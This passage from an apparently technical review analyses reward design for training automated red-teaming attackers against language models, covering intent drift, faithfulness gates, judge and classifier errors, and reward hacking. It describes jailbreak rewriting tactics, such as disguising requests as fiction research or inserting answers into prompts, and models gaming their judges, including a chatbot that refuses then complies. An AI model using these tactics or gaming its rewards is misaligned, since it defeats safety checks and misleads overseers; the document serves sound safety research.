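| Partly softened request, borderline reply | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Faithful rewrite, harmful reply | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

A rewrite that abandoned the seed and a copy of the seed that achieved nothing both score 0.50 when the two measures are averaged. Multiplying the measures instead brings both scores close to zero, because a high value on one can't make up for a low value on the other.

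The two formulas also reward increases in the harm score differently. If faithfulness is 0.1, raising the harm score by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the average but only 0.01 to the product. An attacker trained on the average can therefore keep increasing its reward while pursuing the wrong request. Beutel and colleagues' averaged graders had this weakness, and their attackers scored far better on general harmfulness than on the assigned goals.

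Group-relative training weakens the protection, because the advantages don't depend on the absolute size of the rewards. Suppose seven faithful rewrites are refused and earn 0, while one unfaithful rewrite earns a product of 0.09. Its advantage is √7, or about 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. The attacker therefore learns to drift from the original request, because no faithful rewrite earned a reward. Adding 0.1 to the standard deviation before dividing, as Liu and colleagues do, would cut that advantage to about 0.61. A gate would remove it altogether, because all eight rewards would then be zero.

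### An intent score on the reply

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, train a 14-billion-parameter attacker to rewrite harmful questions for Llama 3.1 8B, using the product

R = B × I

B measures how well the rewrite got past the target's refusals, and I measures how far the reply fulfils the original request. The first score is

B = (1 − r)(s + c) / 2

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is how specific the harmful information is, and c is how convincing the reply is. With s = 0.8 and c = 0.9, B is 0.85. The reward is then 0.77 if I is 0.9, but only 0.17 if I is 0.2. Any refusal earns zero.

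The paper names two exploits that the product should prevent, intent drift and over-sanitisation. In over-sanitisation, the attacker removes so much from a request that the answer is worthless. But B itself contains an average, so a fluent, harmless reply with s = 0 and c = 1 gets B = 0.5. A softened request therefore still gets some reward unless I is zero.

A separate judge model compares the target's reply with the original request, so the attacker can freely change the wording and surrounding story, provided the reply still delivers what was requested. This suits a test of disguised requests. However, if the attacker writes the harmful answer into its own prompt and the target merely repeats it, the reply still fulfils the original request and I is high. The attacker's instructions forbid it to include answers or operational details, but the reward formula does not enforce this.

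Markasserithodi and colleagues credit the product with eliminating both exploits, but they don't train a comparison attacker on a sum. Their results over three rounds, in which attacker and defender took turns training, are ambiguous. The share of attacks that avoided a refusal rose from 51% to 62% and then 76%, while a quality score for the replies, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts refusals as 0, fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then 0.22.

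They take this as a sign that the product worked, since the attacker couldn't both get past a stronger defender and keep the original intent. But softened requests would also produce more answers of lower quality. The results for each round leave out the intent score, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Products inside a sum

Bullwinkel and colleagues check intent in both of AdvGRPO's main rewards. Like the attack reward, the prompt reward is a product:

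P = f(m + e) / 200

Here f is faithfulness to the objective, m is use of the assigned strategy and e is coherence, each from 0 to 10. A coherent prompt that follows the strategy (m and e both 9) earns 0.81 if f is 9 and 0.09 if f is 1.

Each reward is a product, but AdvGRPO normalises the two separately and then adds them, with the prompt reward at half weight, so a high score on one can still offset a low score on the other. If an attempt is 1.5 standard deviations above the group's average on the attack reward and 2 below it on the prompt reward, the total is 1.5 − 0.5 × 2 = +0.5, and training would tend to make that prompt more likely.

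The paper reports that in conversations of several turns, the attacker commonly starts answering the harmful objective itself. AdvGRPO looks for signs of this, such as code blocks, headings and numbered lists, and sets the prompt reward to zero when it finds them. It leaves the attack reward unchanged, so the attacker could still benefit if the target expands on its answer. An answer written in ordinary paragraphs might also escape the check. The paper's ablation removes the separate normalisation, the ten-step alternation between attacker and defender updates, and the attacker's head start, but not the faithfulness factors.

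*SEMA* (2026), one of the works from which AdvGRPO adapts its attack reward, also limits drift by having the attacker write the whole conversation plan before it sees any reply. The last turn, read in context, should call for the same answer as the original request. Because the plan is fixed, the attacker can't follow the target's replies towards an easier subject, whereas AdvGRPO's attacker reads each reply before writing its next message.

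Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 14-billion-parameter *SEMA* and AdvGRPO attackers against GPT-4.1. On held-out objectives from AdvBench, the list used in training both, *SEMA* succeeded 92.5% of the time and AdvGRPO 90.0%. On the separate HarmBench list, *SEMA* succeeded 84.5% of the time and AdvGRPO 91.0%. The systems differ in too many ways for this comparison to show what the fixed plan contributes.

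### A similarity gate before the target answers

A designer can also check the rewrite before the target sees it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, do this in a system called EvoSafety. Its attacker reads a seed and two examples of known attack methods, then writes a prompt. The reward is

R = J if sim(p, p′) > τ, and 0 otherwise

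J is Qwen3Guard's verdict on the reply, with 0 for safe, 0.5 for controversial and 1 for unsafe. The similarity between the seed p and the rewrite p′ must exceed the threshold τ.

EvoSafety gives the most direct evidence that a faithfulness term is necessary. In a run without the faithfulness gate, the reward kept rising while the attacker's prompts gradually lost the intent of their seeds. In the paper's example, the seed asks for a social security number, but the final prompt contains only rules for formatting a response. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to the classifier, which gave high scores even when the prompt didn't reliably produce harm. This comparison tracks training and doesn't measure the gate's effect on final success rates. The attacker ablation doesn't measure it either, because it removes or changes the example attack methods and leaves the gate in place.

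Earlier systems compared the reply with the seed, so they had to query the target for every rewrite, including useless ones. Checking the prompt first should avoid those wasted queries. If 4 of a seed's 16 rewrites fail the gate, the attacker needs only 12 target queries. However, the printed algorithm queries the target before it calculates the gate, so a literal implementation would save no queries.

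A gate also doesn't reward similarity beyond the threshold. With τ at 0.7, similarities of 0.71 and 0.99 earn the same reward, so the attacker can drift from the seed until it reaches the threshold. Multiplying the reward by similarity would keep rewarding closer prompts, but it would also penalise a successful disguise for looking different from the seed. And if the attacker adds a harmful answer to an on-topic prompt, the similarity may well stay high enough to pass the gate.

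### Choosing what may change

A prompt can't change from safe to unsafe while keeping exactly the same meaning, so a classifier that judged meaning perfectly would give both versions the same score, and the prompt difference would be zero. A positive prompt difference therefore means that the meaning changed or that the classifier scored the same meaning inconsistently. With a perfect faithfulness check, the attacker could earn this reward only by finding classifier errors.

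The reply difference avoids the contradiction because a target can refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another, even though the request is equally harmful in both. The designer has to decide what the attacker may alter before choosing a faithfulness check.

| What may change | What has to stay the same | Comparison that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The topic or type of harm | Prompt difference |
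| Wording | The information or action requested | Reply difference |
| Context, such as a story or earlier turns | The request within that context | Reply difference |
| Only the target's behaviour | The whole prompt | Reply minus its prompt |

If the transformation is allowed to change the request's meaning, adding harm is part of the attacker's task rather than an exploit of the reward. This choice suits a tester who needs many harmful prompts to check an input filter. The other three choices suit tests of the target.

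Context is the hardest case because it can be part of the meaning. The same question about a dangerous dose means something different when it comes from a nurse than when it comes from someone who has just threatened a relative. A designer who lets the attacker change the speaker's stated purpose has to specify whether that makes it a different request. For example, most of AdvGRPO's single-prompt attacks present the objective as research for a novel. These are faithful rewrites if the rule fixes only the information requested, but not if it also fixes the purpose.

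The rule can change during training. Liu and colleagues begin with specific goals and introduce less specific ones as the attacker succeeds, which gives it more freedom. They also note that some goals can be checked exactly, such as whether the reply contains a known string, while others need a graded judgement of meaning.

### Whether embedding similarity can enforce the choice

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model calculates to represent a text's meaning. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions. It takes little compute, but it combines topic, wording and form in one number, so it can't be used to keep some of these fixed while letting the others change.

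The request for a letter about a fence and the request for a threatening letter share a topic and most of their words, so their similarity is probably high, although only the first is harmless. One of EvoSafety's attack methods translates a request into formal logic, which can preserve the request while making it look very different. A similarity threshold strict enough to reject the request for a threatening letter could therefore also reject the logical version.

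EvoSafety also uses embedding similarity when it adds an attack method to its library, to check that the new method's prompts are not too similar to those that existing methods produce for the same request. This makes the problem clearer, because low similarity is taken as evidence of a different method in the library check but of a different request in the reward.

The paper's main text promises a proof that the gate is valid, but the appendix proves something weaker. Let φ(x) be the embedding of a text x, scaled to length 1. The similarity between the seed and the rewrite is then the dot product φ(p) · φ(p′). Zhang and colleagues assume that, for rewrites close to the original intent, the average embedding of the target's replies is roughly a linear function of the rewrite's embedding, Wφ(p′) + b, where W is a matrix and b is now a fixed vector. The expected similarity between the seed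 and the reply is then about

(Wᵀφ(p)) · φ(p′) + constant

Both similarities are linear in φ(p′), but the prompt similarity measures it along φ(p) and the reply similarity measures it along Wᵀφ(p). If these directions differ enough, the two similarities rank rewrites in opposite orders.

Prompt similarity can rank two rewrites in the opposite order from the relevance of their replies. Suppose the seed's embedding is (1, 0) and the rewrites' embeddings are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), so their similarities to the seed are 0.8 and 0.6. Suppose also that the embedding of the target's average reply to each rewrite has that rewrite's two numbers in reverse order. The replies' similarities to the seed are then 0.6 and 0.8, so a gate on prompt similarity at 0.7 would keep the rewrite with the less relevant reply and discard the other. Zhang and colleagues accept this limit and call prompt similarity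 a candidate substitute whose reliability needs testing on data.

### Whether a judge model can enforce it

A judge model can apply a written rule that accepts a new story but rejects a new request. It can also assess separately what the rewrite lost and what it added. A single faithfulness score tends to merge losses, such as a softened request, with additions, such as inserted harm. To check for added harm, the judge has to read the rewrite, because the seed and the reply alone don't show whether the rewrite or the target model supplied the harmful content.

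Markasserithodi and colleagues checked their judge against three of the paper's co-authors, who rated 100 pairs of requests and replies from 0 for an explicit refusal to 5 for a complete answer. The judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human rating. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.47, 0.48 and 0.70 for the three pairs of human raters. The middle of the scale was harder to judge. For example, one request asked the model to explain a national stereotype about drinking, and the reply only defined alcoholism. The raters gave the reply 2, 1 and 2, an average of a third of the maximum, even though it avoided the question.

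This is good evidence that the judge can distinguish refusals from full answers, but weaker evidence that it detects drift, because the replies came from a base model, human writers and synthetic examples, not from a trained attacker's exchanges. A sample with many clear refusals and clear successes can also produce a high correlation even if the judge is unreliable on partly softened requests. A more demanding test would include prompts that already contain the answer and rewrites from late in training, when the attacker has had time to learn what the judge misses.

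## Classifier errors that pay out without any harm

A rewrite can preserve the seed's request and still be rewarded when the target gives no harmful answer. Suppose the target refuses both the seed and the rewrite, but the classifier scores the first refusal at 0.02 and the second, mistakenly, at 0.90. The reply difference is then 0.88, as high as for a harmful answer.

Two kinds of error raise a difference reward. A false alarm, or false positive, is a high unsafe score for a harmless text, and it raises the reward when the harmless text is the transformed one. Missed harm, or a false negative, is a low score for a harmful text, and it raises the reward when the harmful text is the original. If each score is a true value plus an error e, then

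u₁ − u₀ = true change + e₁ − e₀

The only classifier error in an absolute reward is e₁. Subtraction cancels any error the two texts share, but it also lets the attacker gain reward from e₀.

With a fixed seed, the seed's whole score, including the error e₀, cancels within the group, so false alarms are the only classifier errors that affect what the attacker learns. Missed harm matters more when the attacker or the tester chooses among seeds, because harmful originals that score low leave the most room for an increase. Under the reply-minus-prompt gap, the attacker can learn to write prompts whose harm the classifier misses, as well as prompts that draw harmless replies with high scores.

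### How many rewarded flips are real

Real flips from safe to unsafe are usually rare, so even a small false-alarm rate can account for most of the rewarded pairs. Suppose an attacker produces 10,000 pairs, of which 1% have a safe original and an unsafe transformed text. In the other 9,900 pairs, both texts are safe. The classifier correctly labels safe originals 98% of the time and unsafe transformed texts 90% of the time, but it labels safe transformed texts as unsafe 5% of the time. A pair earns the reward if the classifier labels its original safe and its transformed text unsafe.

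Real flips rewarded: 100 × 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 88

False flips rewarded: 9,900 × 0.98 × 0.05 ≈ 485

Only 88 of the 573 rewarded pairs, about 15%, are real. The 98% factor applies equally to real and false pairs, so checking the original doesn't improve this share.

The multiplication assumes that the classifier's errors on the two texts are independent. They probably aren't, but the assumption makes little difference here. Even if the classifier also flagged the transformed version of every harmless original it flagged, there would still be 9,900 × 0.03 = 297 false flips, and the real share would rise only to about 23%.

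The false-alarm rate and the number of real flips matter much more:

| Pairs that really flip | False alarms on harmless text | Real flips rewarded | False flips rewarded | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 88 | 485 | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | 88 | 97 | 48% |
| 1% | 15% | 88 | 1,455 | 6% |
| 10% | 5% | 882 | 441 | 67% |

The problem is worst with a well-defended target, because real flips become rarer as the target improves while false alarms continue at the same rate.

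Missed harm also produces some false flips. Suppose 500 of the 9,900 pairs contain harm in both texts. If the classifier misses 10% of harmful originals and catches 90% of harmful transformed texts, then 500 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 45 of these pairs earn a reward even though the original was already harmful. This figure assumes that the classifier's errors on the two texts are independent. If it always missed the same harm in both texts, none of these pairs would earn a reward.

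*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides a real figure to compare with the 15%. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models and kept only the replies that an automated judge called harmful. People rated 6,642 of these replies and considered 1,437 of them harmful, about 22%, even though the rating scale counted partial compliance and inaccurate instructions as harmful. The paper prints the percentages the other way around, with 78% beside the 1,437 harmful replies and 22% beside the 5,205 harmless ones, but it also reports that more severe ratings were rarer, which fits the counts.

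### How optimisation raises the error rate

The calculation above treats the false-alarm rate as fixed, but an attacker that tries many prompts gets many chances to trigger a false alarm. With a 5% rate and independent errors, 20 harmless replies have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request with small random changes to the characters. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after each attack's rate was multiplied by the share of flagged replies that were really harmful.

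They suggest collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged replies are actually harmful and the judge's errors are independent, five flagged replies have a 71% chance of including at least one harmful reply. Collecting more replies helps much less if they all fool the judge in the same way.

Training can also increase the false-alarm rate. The clearest measurements come from mathematics, where the correct answers are known. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small models to solve school arithmetic problems, using rewards from a judge model that saw each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and three judges from the same family.

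| Judge's size | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy, before → after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% → 33% |

When Wang based the reward on the correct answers instead, the same model ended at 32%, so the fall to 9% was probably caused by the smallest judge's errors rather than the training method. The largest judge accepted one solution in which every step is right except the last, which adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31.

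A red-teaming attacker controls the target's reply less directly than these models controlled their own solutions, so the classifier's error rate might rise more slowly. But if it tripled, as it roughly did for the largest judge, the share of real flips in the earlier example would fall from 15% to 6%, unless training also found more real flips.

A classifier is more likely to misjudge unusual text. Some attacks append strings of odd tokens to the prompt, which can distort the replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested how well the judge JailJudge ranked harmful replies from Llama 3.1 8B above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. JailJudge scored 0.64 on replies to an attack of this type and 0.48 on replies to a version that used judge scores to guide its search. Across several attacks, human ratings of harm did not clearly rise as optimisation continued.

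The researchers tested the judges only on replies that another judge had already flagged, which removed the obvious refusals, so these results do not mean that judges are close to chance on all replies. Replies to unaltered requests were also among the hardest to judge for Llama 3.1 8B, so odd wording can't be the whole explanation.

### A classifier that scored refusals as toxic

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, encountered this problem with an earlier generation of models. They trained GPT-2 as an attacker using GFlowNet fine-tuning, which aims to make the attacker generate each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, so that it keeps a range of successful prompts instead of settling on one.

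The main part of the reward is the classifier's toxicity probability, averaged over five replies and raised to the tenth power. At a probability of 0.96 this part is 0.66, and at 0.02 it is practically zero. If the classifier wrongly scores refusals as toxic, that error can therefore almost entirely determine which prompts the attacker writes.

In one experiment, the researchers replaced Llama Guard with a RoBERTa classifier, a smaller language model that other researchers had trained to recognise hate speech. They print four of the resulting prompts, most of which ask for ways to hurt people with invented names. The target, Llama 2 7B, refused all four. The hate-speech classifier scored these exchanges from 0.72 to 0.96, while Llama Guard scored them from 0.00 to 0.02. The hate-speech classifier's scores were probably high because each refusal repeats the violent or hateful terms of the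 request, and the classifier also sees the prompt. Two other reinforcement-learning methods exploited the same weakness.

Training with Llama Guard reduced the problem, and the attacker then found prompts that drew genuinely toxic replies. The paper supports this with printed examples rather than measured error rates. In the main experiments on safety-trained targets, Llama Guard both provided the training reward and scored the tests, so the results wouldn't reveal its false alarms.

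Lee, Kim and colleagues kept the hate-speech classifier for GPT-2 and Dolly, two targets with little or no safety training. A classifier that mislabels refusals as abuse does less damage when the target rarely refuses. Its error rate on one target is therefore a poor predictor of its error rate on another.

Subtracting the prompt's score would probably have removed much of the false reward, because the words that triggered the classifier were already in the prompt. The reply difference would offer less protection, because an attacker could still earn reward by adding violent words to a mild seed and getting the target to repeat them in its refusal.

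### Harm that a judge misses

When the judge misses harm in a target's reply, the failure stays hidden and the attacker gets no reward for finding it. *Red-Bandit* reports that GPT-4o often missed harm in replies with a harmless-looking style. In the paper's example, the attacker asks the target to imagine being an expert in car theft and describe how to avoid getting caught. The target replies with an academic-style, step-by-step guide to analysing vehicle theft, which GPT-4o labels safe.

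The example is not entirely convincing, because GPT-4o's verdict may well be right. The printed steps are to define the scope of the analysis, gather data and look for patterns, and none of them explains how to steal a car. The paper nevertheless left GPT-4o's verdicts out of its results on this set of requests and relied on the refusal-phrase test, which would count this reply as a successful attack.

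In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) describe a style that seems to mislead judges more seriously. They trained chatbots, rather than attackers, to avoid harmful replies. When the open classifier WildGuard supplied the reward, some replies late in training began with a refusal and then gave the requested content anyway. One of the two models monitoring the training flagged these replies as harmful, but the other, Qwen3Guard, labelled only 18 of 310 unsafe. No person checked them, so it is uncertain how many were harmful.

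In a reply difference, the low score of such a reply hides a real success if the reply answers the rewrite. If it answers the seed, the low score makes the target look safe at the start, and an openly harmful reply to the rewrite then earns a large reward for a failure that was already there.

The main judge in the study was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers a fixed question with a probability. Of 267 replies that people had labelled harmful, Jev rated 30 as safe with at least 93% confidence. It never flagged a harmless reply with that much confidence, so an attacker with an absolute reward would find few errors to exploit. An attacker with a difference reward could still exploit the missed harmful replies, because about one in nine harmful originals would look safe to Jev.

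### Attacks that leave out the test value

Liu and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia examined false rewards in a working red-teaming system. Manual checks in early tests had shown that the reward overstated the number of real breaks. Their system gives each attempt a compliance score c, where 1 means the target followed the policy completely. The attacker receives a reward of 1 − c, and an attempt counts as a break if c is below 0.25.

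One task tests a detector for personal data. The attacker receives a specific value, such as a name or telephone number, and must include it in a text without the detector flagging it. The reward increases with the detector's confidence that the text contains nothing personal. The easiest way to win is to leave the value out, since the detector then correctly finds nothing. The attacker can also change a digit, but then the result no longer applies to the assigned value.

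The live system already withholds the reward when it can't find an exact match for the value. But requiring an exact match also rejects legitimate disguises, such as a name in unusual Unicode letters that a person can still read. Liu and colleagues therefore compared other checks. One turns the text into an image, reads it with a text-recognition model and looks for the value in the result. The others use Jev or Opus 4.8, a large language model from Anthropic. The tests used 800 cases based on the attacker's own prompts and 1,200 adapted from a public collection.

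| Check | Attacker's prompts: valid attacks rejected | Attacker's prompts: invalid attacks accepted | Public set: valid attacks rejected | Public set: invalid attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier language-model check | 11.0% | 13.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Image reading and matching | 19.0% | 5.0% | 8.3% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Jev | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

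Jev and Opus are too close to rank with confidence, but Jev is faster, with a median of 0.18 seconds per check against 3.6 seconds for Opus.

The share of accepted attempts that are invalid also depends on the base rate. If an attacker has learned to leave the value out in 90% of its attempts, 900 of every 1,000 attempts are invalid. At Jev's error rates, the check would accept about 23 of these and 97 of the 100 valid attacks, so nearly a fifth of the accepted attempts would be invalid.

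### Credit for the wrong violation

A judge can also count a real fault towards the wrong goal. In an invented example from the paper, the attacker's goal is to obtain a recipe for chocolate cake. The target reveals someone's email address and telephone number but gives no recipe, and the judge records a break. The leak may be worth reporting separately, but the reward trains the attacker as if its prompt were a good way to get the recipe.

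The bank's judge already receives the goal, its success criterion, and a rule to reject breaks that result from an unrelated failure, but it still made mistakes. Liu and colleagues looked for breaks where the explanation from Opus 4.8 suggested that the reply had violated something other than the intended policy. They found 274, and one author confirmed that the target had not broken the intended policy in any of them. Jev rejected 223 (81.4%).

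A judge that rejected everything would score 100% on this test, so Jev's general strictness matters. On a larger set of recorded exchanges, Jev rejected about a third of the breaks that Opus had credited, so it was much more likely to reject a known error than an ordinary credited break. The study doesn't establish how many of these rejected breaks were further errors by Opus and how many were real breaks that Jev missed.

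The larger set also shows why agreement with an existing judge is a poor measure of accuracy. Laya, an open model with 421 million parameters, agreed with Opus on 52.7% of exchanges before training on Opus's verdicts and 92.3% afterward. Jev agreed on only 80.3%. But a model trained on Opus's verdicts may also learn Opus's errors, and Liu and colleagues did not test Laya on the 274 known mistakes.

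### Failed calls counted as wins

Technical faults can look like successful attacks. A guardrail may be offline, a validator may let everything through after an error, or a judge may return text that the software can't read. Under fail-closed scoring, such an attempt counts as fully compliant and earns no reward. Liu and colleagues apply this rule to empty replies from the target and to unreadable verdicts from the judge.

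They also remove attempts with failed calls before training, because a placeholder reward of zero would distort the comparison within the group. Suppose three attacks receive rewards of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and the call for a fourth fails. The three valid rewards average 0.5, so the weakest attack is 0.2 below average. Counting the failed call as zero lowers the average to 0.375, which puts the weakest attack only 0.075 below it. The attacker would also learn to avoid the fourth prompt, although nobody knows whether it worked.

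Fail-closed scoring can hide real failures. If a harmful reply contains formatting that makes the judge's verdict unreadable, the attack is dropped from training no matter how well it worked. The bank's system tracks invalid attempts separately, so a tester can look for such patterns.

Liu and colleagues tested the alternative judges and checks only on recorded or prepared examples. They did not train an attacker with Jev as the outcome judge, so the results can't show whether using Jev would lead to better attacks or give the attacker different errors to exploit. They selected the 274 mistakes because the explanations looked suspicious, so the number doesn't measure how common such mistakes are. A judge's mistake also doesn't prove that the attacker has learned to cause it. A false win could still have lasting effects, since the system may generate a misleading goal again after that goal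 has earned a reward.

### Which remedy catches which error

No single remedy covers all of these errors:

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Second classifier | Errors peculiar to the first classifier | Errors that both make |
| Ensemble of judges | Errors that only a minority makes | Errors that most of the judges share |
| Check for a prescribed value | Attacks that omit or change the value | Wrong verdicts on the target's reply |
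| Fail-closed scoring | Failed calls and unreadable verdicts | Verdicts that are readable but wrong |
| Human check of rewarded pairs | False alarms and missed harm in originals | Real flips that earned no reward |

The benefit of a second classifier depends on how many errors it shares with the first. In the example with 573 rewarded pairs, suppose a second classifier must also flag the transformed text. If it has the same error rates but makes independent mistakes, 79 real flips and 24 false ones remain, so 77% of the rewarded pairs are real. If it repeats half of the first classifier's false alarms, 243 false flips remain and only 25% of the rewarded pairs are real.

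Evidence on missed harm suggests that classifiers' errors often overlap substantially. Lee, Moon and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 harmful replies that Jev confidently passed, when it would have missed about three if their errors were independent. WildGuard missed 16 of the 30.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily solve this. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges with an overall accuracy of 51% to 59% were right on only 17% to 30% of the replies that all the other judges got wrong. For some types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously on verdicts that people rejected.

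Many systems use a different judge only for the final test. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) does this with GPT-4o and adds a human evaluation, but leaves reward ensembles and human checks during training to future work. A final test can show that the attacker exploited the training judge, but it doesn't prevent this.

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) instead varied the training reward. Their NVIDIA system gives a judge model a separate written rubric for each of many goals, and they found no significant reward hacking. In earlier trials with a single goal and a rule-based detector as the reward, the attacks were simpler and reward hacking was more common. Because the number of goals changed along with the type of reward, the rubrics may not be the only reason for the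 improvement.

Their attacker with the best validation score raised its success rate from 34% to 85% on the training goals, as scored by a judge with the same kind of rubric. On new goals scored by rule-based detectors, the rate rose from 21% to 29%. The new goals may have been harder, but the difference shows how much a reported gain can depend on the combination of goals and scorer.

An extra check can increase reward hacking if the attacker can satisfy it easily. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer or refuse questions about images. When the reward compared answers with a reference, the smallest model showed reward hacking in 25.5% of its responses to clear cases and 30.6% of its responses to ambiguous ones. Adding a keyword check for visual evidence raised these figures to 27.7% and 36.7%. Using a model to judge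 the meaning of the evidence reduced hacking, but the researchers tested this on a different task, answering questions about charts.

Yao and colleagues also measure how often hacking occurs among responses whose reward rose during training. When this rate is higher than the rate among all responses, the reward gains are concentrated on bad responses. A red-teaming team could likewise check the pairs whose rewards rose most, where exploited errors are most likely to be.

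Human checks can find errors that every automated judge shares, but people also disagree. Two annotators reviewed 200 late replies from Lee, Moon and colleagues' chatbots. In their final labels, they marked ten replies as harmful that Jev had confidently judged safe, and two of the strongest language models caught only one of the ten. But the annotators had not both independently chosen "harmful" for any of the ten, so some of them may be borderline rather than clear errors by the judges.

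The sample also needs enough labels to be informative, and labels used to tune a judge can't also be used to measure its accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 software projects used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

The errors people find depend on which pairs they read. In the earlier example, a random sample of 100 rewarded pairs would contain about 15 real flips, enough to show that most of the reward is false. Control comparisons could also help estimate the false-alarm rate. The 12 real flips that the classifier missed are among more than 9,400 unrewarded pairs, so a random sample of 100 of those would most likely contain none. To find them, a tester has to read replies where errors are more likely, such as those that score just below the threshold or begin with a refusal and then continue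 at length.

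## What a rise in the unsafe score does and does not show

Even when people confirm that a reply is harmful, a rise in the unsafe score doesn't show where the harm came from. Suppose a seed scores 0.05 and the target's reply to the attacker's rewrite scores 0.95. The seed may already have been harmful, in wording that the classifier didn't recognise. The attacker may have added the harm while rewriting. Or both prompts may have been harmless, and the harm may have come only from the target. The rise is 0.90 in all three cases, but the remedy could be a better classifier in the first, a stricter rule for rewrites in the second, or a change to the target in the third.

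### Three causes of the same rise

Scoring the rewrite as well as the seed and the reply separates one of these causes from the other two:

| Where the harm came from | Seed | Rewrite | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seed, where the classifier missed it | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The rewrite | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| The target | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The middle column shows harm that the attacker inserted, as in the threatening letter to the neighbour. The first and last rows have the same three scores, so no formula based on those scores can tell them apart, and someone has to read the prompts.

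Brack, Schramowski and Kersting (2023), in *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks*, found both kinds of prompt in one collection. They took more than 4,700 prompts that users had written for the image generator Stable Diffusion and removed those containing any of 800 words banned by Midjourney, a rival service. About 1,100 of the remaining prompts had at least a 50% chance of producing an inappropriate image. Some had passed the filter because of a misspelling, or because the list contained "blood" but not "bleeding", so the prompts themselves were harmful. Others combined ordinary words such as "gorgeous" and "torso", which the generator reliably turned into pictures of naked women. The paper doesn't count the two groups separately, so the 1,100 reflects weaknesses in the filter and the generator together.

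*ASTRA* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a system for testing AI coding assistants, classifies failures by the prompt that reaches the model. A failure on an inherently unsafe prompt means the model did not detect malicious intent, while a failure on a benign prompt means it mishandled an ordinary task. In one example, the user asks an assistant to complete some database code in which a variable called "trusted_name" holds unchecked text from a web request. Some models consider the code safe because of the variable's name, but the code lets outsiders insert their own database commands. A general safety classifier might well miss this fault too, so *ASTRA* also uses a program that inspects source code for security flaws.

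By this distinction, the first two rows of the table involve unsafe prompts and the third involves a benign one. The distinction doesn't separate the first two rows from each other, because it depends only on the prompt the target receives, not on the earlier version of that prompt. An ordinary jailbreak also starts from an unsafe prompt. The target refuses an openly harmful request, then answers a disguised version of it. That is a real fault, but it isn't evidence that the target gives harmful replies to harmless requests.

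### Why low scores tend to rise on a second reading

Part of a rise can come from how the tester chose the seeds. When a measurement contains random error, the lowest readings are low partly by chance, so they tend to be higher when measured again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who found that the children of tall parents are, on average, shorter than their parents. The paper warns that the effect can easily be mistaken for a treatment effect when there is no comparison group.

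Suppose every seed has a true score of 0.30, and each reading adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. A tester who keeps only seeds with readings below 0.20 will keep about 16% of them, with an average reading of 0.15. A second reading has a new error, so the same seeds now average 0.30, twice their first average, although the seeds themselves haven't changed.

The effect is smaller when the seeds' true scores also vary. If they vary around 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the seeds with a first reading below 0.20 average 0.12 on that reading and 0.21 on the second. The rise is 0.09 instead of 0.15 because some of the low readings belong to seeds that really are safer.

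A classifier normally gives identical text the same score, so scoring the same prompt again won't reveal its error. The error changes when the tester samples a new reply or changes the wording. A seed might score 0.10 only because one phrase misleads the classifier. Almost any rewording would remove that phrase and raise the score, whether or not the rewording was an attack.

A gate on the seed's score is the kind of selection that causes this. *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* describes the equivalent in medicine, where a trial admits only patients whose symptom score passes a cut-off.

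Cacioli's *Beyond the Mean* (2026) found the same pattern in language models. He gave 2,000 exam questions to two versions of Llama, ten times each, and set aside those that both versions always got right or always got wrong. Among the remaining questions, the older version answered 454 correctly at most 20% of the time. The newer version did reliably better on 163 of these and reliably worse on none. The older version answered another 187 correctly at least 80% of the time, and the newer version did reliably worse on 105 of these and reliably better on none. Overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 percentage points.

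Averages over ten answers were quite stable, so random error can't explain most of these changes. Different questions were also hard for the two versions, and questions with scores at either extreme have little room to become more extreme. Rewriting can produce the same pattern even with a noise-free classifier if seed and rewrite scores are imperfectly correlated.

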